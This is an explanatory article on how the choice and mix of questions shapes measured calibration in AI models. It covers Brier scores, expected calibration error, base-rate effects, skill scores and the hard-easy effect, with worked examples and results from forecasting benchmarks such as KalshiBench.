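# How the Choice of Questions Distorts Measured Calibration in AI Models

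## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. The statistician A. P. Dawid set out this requirement in 1982, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

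For a language model, calibration usually concerns its confidence, the probability it gives that its own answer is right. Answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. A user who reads "95% sure" next to a drug dosage relies on that number, and so does a program that acts on a model's output without human review. Developers rarely publish evidence of whether their models are well calibrated. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark scores and no calibration results.

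Researchers test calibration both on questions with known answers and on forecasts. With known answers, the model picks or writes an answer, and the outcome is whether it matches the key. In forecasting, the model gives the probability that an event will happen, and the outcome is whether it does. The arithmetic is the same because every question yields a probability *p* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y* that is 1 or 0. But the share of forecasting questions that turn out Yes depends only on the questions, while the share of right answers also depends on the model, so a better model produces different outcomes on the same questions.

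Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right, and a negative value is underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points. In a yes-or-no forecast, a 10% probability of Yes means 90% confidence in No. Subtracting the share of Yes outcomes from the mean probability of Yes therefore shows only whether a model predicts too many events. Its forecasts could still be far too extreme in both directions.

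### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate token at each step. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of all its tokens, each computed given the question and the tokens already written. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so evaluators often take its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 have a product of about 0.65, and its cube root is about 0.87.

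Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, tends to leave these probabilities calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that if scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would lower the training loss, training has not reached a minimum. A well-trained model should therefore have little miscalibration that such scaling could fix. The argument covers text like the training text, and the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant can undo this calibration. OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

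Many companies do not expose token probabilities, so evaluators often ask the model to state its confidence. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) end each four-option question by asking for a whole number from 0 to 100, and tell the model that 100 means certainty and 25 means a random guess. This method works with any model, though the numbers can be crude. Michael and colleagues found that 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on one task were multiples of five, compared with 61% for models that reason at length before they answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models answering scientific questions defaulted to a handful of high scores, which did not correlate with accuracy. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and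 was right more often when it gave higher numbers.

Models do not always give a usable confidence figure. In the audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the small model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable figure in only 0.2% of cases on one dataset after the prompt was reworded. How evaluators handle such gaps affects which questions count. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would favor the models that refuse hard questions most often. Michael and colleagues drop unusable responses and then keep only the questions that every model answered, which cut their set of law-school logic problems from 230 to 86.

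A third source of confidence scores is agreement among repeated answers. If a model answers the same question ten times and seven of the answers match, its confidence in that answer is 0.7. This method requires generating ten full answers per question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares alternatives that need less computation, such as asking the model whether it can answer correctly and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or training a small linear predictor on the model's internal activations.

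These methods can give quite different results for the same model. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* compares the calibration error of stated confidence with that of token probabilities on the same questions. On the easier benchmarks, the difference ranged from about −0.32 to +0.30, depending on the model and dataset. Anyone reporting a calibration result therefore has to say which source of confidence they used. Most of the results below use stated confidence.

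### Brier score, calibration error and the reliability diagram

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome over *N* questions:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, and 0 means certainty and correctness every time. Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting the answers into *M* bins of similar confidence. For each bin the evaluator takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of answers *n* in the bin:

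$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr| .$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 80% confidence on five of them and gets all five right. It states 60% on the other five and gets two right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so overconfidence is zero. But ECE is 0.2, because confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each bin. For the Brier score, the five answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each, the two right answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each, and the three wrong answers contribute 0.36 each. These add up to 1.60, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.16.

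A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, one point is above the diagonal at (0.8, 1.0), where the model is underconfident, and one is below it at (0.6, 0.4), where the model is overconfident. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows whether each error is overconfidence or underconfidence. It also shows when a model's stated confidence is almost unrelated to its accuracy. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst of 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, had a nearly flat curve because its accuracy was about the same whatever probability it stated.

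Both the diagram and ECE depend on the choice of bins. If a single bin covers everything from 50% to 100%, the two errors in the example cancel and ECE drops to zero. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for a stated confidence of exactly 100%. With few questions, each bin also has sampling error.

ECE has a worse weakness, which more data will not fix. If the model had stated 70% on all ten questions, its ECE would be zero because seven answers were right, but its confidence would not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. The table compares this case with the model's original confidence levels and with the best levels anyone could have assigned to the two groups in hindsight.

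| Confidence on the ten answers | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five, 60% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% on the first five, 40% on the rest | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The uninformative model has a better ECE than the original but a worse Brier score. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from forecasting. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and forecasters give the probability that each will become Pope. A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. Events with a 10% forecast then happen 20% of the time and events with a 0.5% forecast never happen, so this forecaster's ECE is about 0.01, compared with zero for the first. The second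 forecaster is clearly more useful and has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

The Brier score gets this right because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. A line of algebra shows why. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *p*, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

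which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.7, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, 90% costs 0.25 and 100% costs 0.30. The logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is proper too, and far harsher on a confident miss. Plain accuracy does not reward honest probabilities in this way: once an evaluator rounds forecasts to Yes or No, 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

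The last term in that formula, *q*(1 − *q*), does not depend on *p*. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.1875 for a blind guess among four options and about 0.01 for a one-in-a-hundred event, and no forecaster can get below it without further information. So a Brier score combines calibration with how predictable the questions are and with discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The next section covers the standard way to split the score into these parts, along with base rates. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, 0.103, but Claude had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086) and Gemini the higher accuracy (83% against 76%).

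### Calibrated on which questions?

Every measure so far is an average over questions. The definition of calibration has the same dependence built in. Written out in full, a model is calibrated on a population *D* of questions if

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl(\text{right}\mid\text{confidence}=p\bigr)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ it states},$$

where *x* ∼ *D* means a question drawn at random from that population. Without *D* the left-hand side has no value. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call calibration a "population-level property" for this reason.

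Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every chemistry and history question, and gets 95% of the chemistry and 65% of the history right. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but underconfident by 15 points on chemistry alone and overconfident by 15 points on history alone. Its measured calibration therefore depends on the mix of questions, even though the model stays the same. A model is calibrated on every mix only if its confidence on each question equals its chance of answering that question correctly. Yang and colleagues call that chance the model's expected accuracy, and estimate it by sampling 100 answers to the same question.

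It helps to distinguish the question set, which is used to score a model, from the target population, which is all the questions the result is meant to cover. A benchmark is a sample from some population, but its makers often do not say which one. One author wrote all 200 questions in ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant and colleagues), with 50 in each of four categories meant to provoke different kinds of error. Paleka and colleagues count 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in ForecastBench, a large forecasting benchmark, as coming from a single database of armed conflicts. Both sets can be useful, but neither is a random sample of the questions people ask chatbots.

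OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had very different calibration results on two benchmarks. On ConfidenceBench, at its standard setting, it answered 77% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.067. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions, which went to human reviewers only if several leading models had failed to answer them correctly. GPT-5 answered 25.3% of these correctly, a figure the University of Sydney (2026) also gives, and its calibration error was 50 on a scale of 100. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The change of formula cannot fully explain the higher error. Since no gap exceeds 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.50 means an ECE of at least 0.25 on the same bins, more than three times the ConfidenceBench figure.

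Some of the difference may have other causes. The prompts differed, and only 24% of the exam is multiple choice, whereas all of ConfidenceBench is. The exam scores also date from August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 53% by June 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, so the difficulty of even a fixed list of questions depends partly on the model answering it.

Yang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, using the same procedure throughout. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with public weights, how likely it was to answer each question correctly, and compared that estimate with its expected accuracy. Using expected accuracy instead of a single right or wrong answer removes the *q*(1 − *q*) term and leaves only the error in the confidence. The mean squared error was 0.019 on a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.189 on SimpleQA Verified, a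 set of hard factual questions. These correspond to typical errors of about 14 and 43 percentage points.

The audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports a similar result for stated confidence, describing overconfidence as "task-dependent rather than a single global model property". Training a model to be calibrated may not remove this dependence. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions. After training, the models' confidence tracked their true accuracy on questions close to the training data. In other domains it tracked only how concentrated their answers were, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would report high confidence in it. An evaluator who tested such a model only on questions like those in its training would miss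 this problem.

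## How base rates change a Brier score

In a desert town where it rains one day in fifty, a forecaster can say "2%" every morning and get a Brier score of about 0.02. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning gets 0.25. Both forecasters know only how often it rains, but the second score is more than twelve times the first. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of events that happen or of questions that turn out Yes. Mason (2008), in *Understanding forecast verification statistics*, notes that a Brier score of 0.1 is a better result when events happen about half the time than when they almost always or almost never happen. When events are very common or very rare, a forecaster soon learns to give probabilities close to 1 or 0 and gets a low score with little effort.

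### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, one of which depends only on the base rate. To derive the split, put all forecasts that state the same probability into one group. Suppose $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts state $p_k$, and a share $o_k$ of those events happen. The mean squared error within the group is

$$o_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-o_k)p_k^2=(p_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k).$$

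This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with an observed frequency in place of the true probability. The weighted average of $o_k$ over all groups is the base rate $b$, and the weighted average of $o_k^2$ exceeds $b^2$ by the variance of the group frequencies around $b$. Averaging over the groups therefore gives

$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-b)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

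Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a word forecasters also use for settling a question's answer. Outcome uncertainty peaks at 0.25, when half the events happen.

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition* that miscalibration and discrimination are also differences between Brier scores. Replacing each stated probability with how often the events given that probability happened improves the score by the amount of miscalibration. A forecaster who always states the base rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*), the outcome uncertainty. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than that constant forecast.

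The model from the previous section that gave 80% confidence on five questions and 60% on another five had a Brier score of 0.16. It answered seven of the ten correctly, so outcome uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Confidence differed from accuracy by 0.2 in both groups, which adds 0.2² = 0.04. The groups' accuracies, 100% and 40%, each differed from the 70% average by 0.3, which subtracts 0.3² = 0.09. Stating 70% on all ten questions gave a worse score because losing the 0.09 reduction for discrimination outweighed removing the 0.04 penalty for miscalibration.

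In forecasting, outcome uncertainty depends only on the questions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses the fact that it cancels when two forecasters answer the same questions, so the difference between their scores comes only from miscalibration and discrimination. On questions with known answers, *b* is the model's own accuracy, so outcome uncertainty does not cancel. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on Brier score in tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, but their accuracies of 76% and 83% gave them outcome uncertainties of 0.18 and 0.14. Gemini's score came more from getting answers right, while Claude's came more from confidence figures that matched its accuracy and separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

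Murphy's formula is exact only when all the forecasts in a group give the same probability. Evaluators often use wider bins, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe's *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* shows that the formula then needs two more terms. One adds the variance of the stated probabilities within each bin, and the other subtracts twice their covariance with the outcomes. If the ten answers all go into one bin, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero and the three standard terms add up to 0.21. The variance term adds 0.01 and the covariance term subtracts 0.06, so the total is again 0.16. For 4,928 real forecasts of sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific, the sum of the three standard terms exceeded the true score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few bins.

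Stephenson and colleagues count the extra terms as part of discrimination, because recalibrating the forecasts cannot easily remove them. Siegert's score differences include them in miscalibration, so two evaluators can report different amounts of miscalibration for the same forecasts. Very small groups cause a different problem. If every forecast has its own group, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, so discrimination comes out perfect for any forecaster and the whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Language models often state confidence in multiples of five, so grouping by the exact figure is usually practical if the question set is large.

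### The Brier skill score

Forecasters usually allow for the base rate by comparing a Brier score with that of a simple reference forecast:

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{ref}}}.$$

The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of a forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. If the reference always states the base rate *b*, its Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*), which is the outcome uncertainty. Skill is then discrimination minus miscalibration, all divided by that uncertainty.

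A calibrated forecaster says 10% on half the questions in one set and 90% on the rest. Its expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per question for either forecast. In a second set, every question has a 10% chance of resolving yes and the forecaster always says 10%, so the expected penalty is again 0.09.

| Question set | Base rate | Outcome uncertainty | Discrimination | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
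| Half deserve 10%, half deserve 90% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| All deserve 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on both sets and has the same Brier score on each. But its error is almost two thirds lower than the reference's on the mixed set and no lower on the uniform set.

Evaluators commonly compute the base rate from the test questions themselves. This gives the reference forecast an unfair advantage, because it uses the share of those questions that turned out Yes, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that forecasts with some skill can therefore have skill scores near or below zero. The skill score also stops being proper, except in the limit of very many questions, because its denominator now depends on the outcomes.

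Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to dividing by the reference score because this biases the result in small samples. For example, if two sets of point forecasts have equally large random errors, the skill of one relative to the other should be zero, but with *N* forecasts it averages −2/(*N* − 2), or −0.11 for 20 forecasts. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two scores, which does not have this bias.

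### Pooling questions with different base rates

A skill score can also be far too high. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined two islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on the warm island and −α on the cold one. The event to forecast is a maximum above zero. For each day, the simulation draws 100 more temperatures from the same island's distribution and uses the share above zero as the forecast. These draws are independent of that day's actual temperature, so skill should be zero.

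Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island for each value of α and calculated skill on both islands' days together. Skill rose as the two climates moved apart, and for large α the forecasts looked nearly perfect. The normal distribution implies that when α is 1, the temperature exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasting each island's own frequency every day gives a Brier score of 0.13. The reference forecast is the pooled base rate of 50%, which scores 0.25, so skill is 0.47. When α is 2, the frequencies are 98% and 2%, and skill is 0.91.

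The forecasts beat the reference only because the reference gives the same probability for both islands. All of the measured discrimination comes from the difference between the islands. If the questions came in two recognizable kinds, the forecaster who earned a skill of 0.64 by saying 10% and 90% may only have identified each question's kind and given the base rate for that kind. Pooling also hides differences between forecasters, because good and mediocre forecasts both have a measured skill near 1 when the climates are far apart.

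Real forecasts show the same inflation. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the contiguous United States with the equitable threat score, a measure for yes-or-no forecasts that should give random guesses a zero. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.42. Sorting places into six groups by how often it rains, scoring each group, and averaging the results gave about 0.28.

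Hamill and Juras's second simulation examines how much each island contributes to pooled skill. The event is now a temperature above 2. One island's forecasts are still unrelated to its weather, while the other's have a 0.9 correlation with the weather there. When they made temperatures on the predictable island more variable, the event became more common there and pooled skill rose, although the correlation stayed at 0.9. At the widest spread, the event happened on 26% of days on the predictable island and 2.3% on the other.

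This happens because pooled skill weights each group by its outcome uncertainty as well as its size. Even if the reference uses each island's own base rate, pooled skill averages the two islands' skills with weights proportional to the number of days times *b*(1 − *b*). At the widest spread, the predictable island gets 89% of the weight, though it has only half the days.

So the obvious repair, giving the reference each group's own base rate, fixes the first simulation but not the second. Hamill and Juras propose a calculation that fixes both: work out the skill score separately within each group of similar base rate, then average the results in proportion to the number of questions:

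$$\mathrm{BSS}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}_g}{\mathrm{BS}_{\mathrm{ref},g}}\right).$$

Here *g* runs over the groups. If two equally large groups have skills of 0 and 1, the result is 0.5.

Another option is to change the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for example by forecasting whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median, but this may not be the question people wanted answered. Using separate groups also has drawbacks, because small groups give noisy skill scores and one extreme value can dominate the average. Base rates estimated from a handful of test questions also fit those questions too well, which makes the forecaster look worse by comparison. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating base rates from independent data where possible, and checking before any comparison that a forecast of the local base rate scores zero.

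### When pooled skill is legitimate

Pooled skill is arguably correct for the reference it uses, a forecaster who knows only the overall base rate. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras accept the arithmetic but argue that people will mistake differences in climate for forecasting ability. This is convincing for weather stations, because everyone knows where the station is and past records supply the local base rate.

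A language model usually gets no such records with a question. To forecast whether a bill will become law by March, it has to decide which other bills are comparable and recall how often they passed in time. If it gives 3% to a newly introduced bill and 90% to one awaiting signature, that distinction is useful, even if the model cannot tell which newly introduced bills are more likely to pass. Measuring skill within groups would give the model no credit for the distinction. Evaluators could also make the groups as narrow as they liked, and in a group of one question the base rate equals the outcome, so no forecaster could beat it.

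Siegert suggests using as the reference an easily available forecast that people would use if they did not have the one under test. If users can look up how often each kind of event happens, the reference should use the group base rates. If users want the model to recognize the kind of event for them, pooled skill is a legitimate measure. Publishing both skill figures would show how much of a model's skill comes from that recognition.

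Sometimes even the right group's base rate is too weak a reference. For forecasts of average European summer temperature, Siegert replaced the long-run distribution with a reference forecast based on the previous summer. This lowered discrimination from 0.079 to 0.043 kelvin on a score that extends the Brier score to continuous quantities. For prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the market price is the natural reference. *Foresight Arena* subtracts a model's Brier score from the market's on the same questions, so a model that copies the price gets zero.

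### Rare events and even odds

Outcome uncertainty also affects which abilities a Brier score rewards. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who states the correct base rate scores 0.25 on the even-odds questions and 0.0475 on the rare events. One specialist predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate of the even-odds questions. Another improves the even-odds score from 0.25 to 0.15 but knows only the base rate of the rare events. The table adds the skill scores calculated from these figures.

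| | Rare-event specialist | Even-odds specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score on rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score on even-odds questions | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Brier score on all 100 | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Skill against the overall base rate of 27.5% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Skill against each group's base rate, pooled | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Average of the two groups' skill scores | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The even-odds specialist has the better Brier score, even though the rare-event specialist made no errors on half the set. Predicting events with a 5% base rate perfectly lowers the score by only 0.0475 per question compared with always forecasting 5%. For events with a base rate below 1%, the improvement is less than 0.01, which a forecaster can also get by distinguishing 40% events from 60% events instead of calling them all 50%. A benchmark that ranks models by average Brier score therefore favors models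 that do well on questions near even odds.

Averaging the groups' skill scores, as Hamill and Juras propose, reverses the ranking. This method is probably better for someone worried about earthquakes or pandemics, but a group of 50 questions with a 5% base rate contains only two or three events, and half of the average would depend on them.

For the same reason, Brier scores from sets with different base rates are not directly comparable. A forecaster who says 5% for every rare event scores 0.0475 without identifying which events are more likely, while the even-odds specialist, who has real ability, scores 0.15. Published scores for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, vary similarly. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a score of 0.096 on ForecastBench, while the KalshiBench paper discussed below gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.20. Those figures could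 come from equally able people answering different questions.

Brier scores from two sets of questions may not be comparable even when the base rates are equal. A set of coin tosses and a set of easy factual questions can both have Yes as the answer half the time. Outcome uncertainty is 0.25 for both, but nobody can expect to score better than that on the coin tosses. Difficulty-adjusted scores, which a later section covers, are meant to correct for this as well.

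### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025) compares language models with a base-rate forecast on KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. From a collection of 1,531 questions, Nel randomly drew 300 that closed after October 1, 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, with at most two from any recurring series. The 300 questions cover 13 categories, and the answer to 40% of them was Yes. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer, followed by a number from 0 to 100 giving its confidence that the answer was Yes.

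ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. A forecaster who always said 40% would get a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 got 0.227, which is a Brier skill score of 0.057, and the other four models had negative skill scores. Nel concludes that most of the models did worse than uninformed guessing and that extended reasoning damages calibration.

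The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation for much of this. The table compares how often each model answered "No" with how often it gave "Yes" a probability below 50%. The two counts should be about equal if the model used the scale as instructed.

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | ECE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | −0.407 |
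| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | −0.437 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | −0.799 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once. The figure was almost certainly its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. When the figure was above 90%, about 72% of its answers were right, but only about a third of the events happened. The scoring therefore treated a correct "no" at 95% as a 95% forecast that the event would happen, which gave it nearly the worst possible score.

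On that reading, GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395 is roughly the difference between its mean stated figure of 80% and the 40% base rate. Its accuracy was 65%, so its answers were overconfident by about 15 percentage points, which is substantial but far less than the reported gap of 40 points. The other three models with negative skill seem to have mixed the two scales, so their results are weak evidence of whether they can beat a base rate. Only Claude's figures mostly fit the instructions.

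Claude's results by category also show how base rates can make Brier scores misleading. Claude had a better Brier score on elections (0.172) than on sports (0.193), and Nel lists both among the subjects on which models do well. But only 21% of the election questions turned out Yes, compared with 35% of the sports questions. A forecaster who always gave those rates as its probabilities would score 0.165 on elections and 0.227 on sports. Relative to those scores, Claude's skill was 0.15 on sports and slightly below zero on elections.

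Giving the reference a separate base rate for each of the 13 categories lowers its overall score from 0.24 to about 0.224, just below Claude's 0.227, which eliminates Claude's advantage. But this comparison is too harsh on Claude. Several categories have fewer than ten questions, and their base rates are calculated from the outcomes, so the reference is partly fitted to the answers. More than half of the drop would be expected even if every category had the same underlying base rate. Given this and the sampling error in 300 questions, the KalshiBench results are not enough to determine whether Claude's forecasts reflected more than how often each kind of question turns out Yes.

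### Newer results on market questions

A larger test gives clearer evidence of skill. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, without access to search, on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward, always stating the base rate scored about 0.216. Four Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6, scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is a skill of about 0.11 to 0.15. All four beat the base-rate forecast by more than sampling error could explain. The small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B did worse than that forecast, at 0.234.

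Three of the four Claude models have estimated or published training cutoffs after June 30, 2025, so they may have seen some of the outcomes. That cannot explain the whole result, because Opus 4.1, with a cutoff in March 2025, had the best score, 0.183. The newer Opus 4.5 scored worse on KalshiBench, at 0.227, but more than half of that gap comes from the difference between the two reference scores, 0.216 and 0.24.

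Li and colleagues found that scores varied far more between subjects than between Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports. This gap does not show that the model has more skill at forecasting weather, because their reference uses one base rate for all nine subjects and weather questions may just have more lopsided outcomes. Using a single base rate also gives a model credit for distinguishing subjects with few Yes outcomes from the rest, as pooling did on the two islands.

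Some tests of newer systems avoid these difficulties by comparing forecasters on the same questions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models forecast the tournament's 104 matches. They made similar predictions and could not beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals competes with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within what chance could produce. Their lead in the second quarter of 2025 was 20 points per question.

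## How the mix of easy and hard questions changes measured overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977, using general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. People were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on sets where they got more, as Juslin, Winman and Olsson recount in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000).

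Language models often show the same effect. Adding hard questions to a test then raises a model's measured overconfidence, and adding easy ones lowers it, sometimes below zero. To see how large the change can be, suppose a model's mean confidence on any type of question is

$$\text{confidence}=0.4+0.5\times\text{accuracy}.$$

On easy questions, the model's accuracy is 0.95 and its average confidence is 0.875, so it is underconfident by 0.075. On hard questions, its accuracy is 0.50 and its average confidence is 0.65, so it is overconfident by 0.15. The table gives its results on three mixes of these questions. The ECE column assumes that its confidence is 0.875 on every easy question and 0.65 on every hard one.

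| Share of easy questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Two thirds | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.695 | 0.59 | +0.105 | 0.135 |

An evaluator would call this model slightly underconfident on the first mix, unbiased on the second and clearly overconfident on the third, although its behavior on each type of question does not change. The errors do not cancel in ECE, but ECE still rises by half from the first mix to the third.

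### Why confidence moves less than accuracy

The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) developed it in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* to reconcile research that had found people underconfident with research that had found them overconfident. They reanalyzed three studies and found that, in the same data, people looked underconfident when the analysis started from the true probabilities and overconfident when it started from the stated ones. A model in which people add random error to their true judgments reproduced both findings.

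For example, suppose a language model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest, and its internal estimates of these chances are accurate. A quarter of the time, at random, it states the wrong one of the two figures. On the easy questions, its mean confidence is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points underconfident. On the hard ones, its mean confidence is 67.5%, which is 7.5 points overconfident. From the hard questions to the easy ones, its mean confidence rises by 15 points while its accuracy rises by 30, which gives the same slope of 0.5 as the formula above.

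If the evaluator sorts the same answers by stated confidence, the errors reverse. The model is now overconfident when its confidence is high (90% stated, 82.5% correct) and underconfident when it is low (60% stated, 67.5% correct). A reliability diagram also sorts answers by stated confidence, so it cannot by itself reveal a hard-easy effect.

Random error pulls average confidence toward the middle because the scale has ends. Error can only lower confidence that should be 100%, and can only raise confidence that should be 50% on a two-option question. Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of this process to almost 40,000 human responses. Error of the size they estimated would by itself produce about 6 points of overconfidence on questions people answer correctly half the time, and about 6 points of underconfidence on questions everyone gets right.

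Missing information has a similar effect, even without random error. If a model cannot tell its easy questions from its hard ones, the best it can do is state the same confidence on all of them. The earlier model, for example, stated 80% on both chemistry and history and was overconfident on history. Neither mechanism requires vanity or wishful thinking, which some psychologists have proposed as causes of human overconfidence.

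### Eleven models on six question sets

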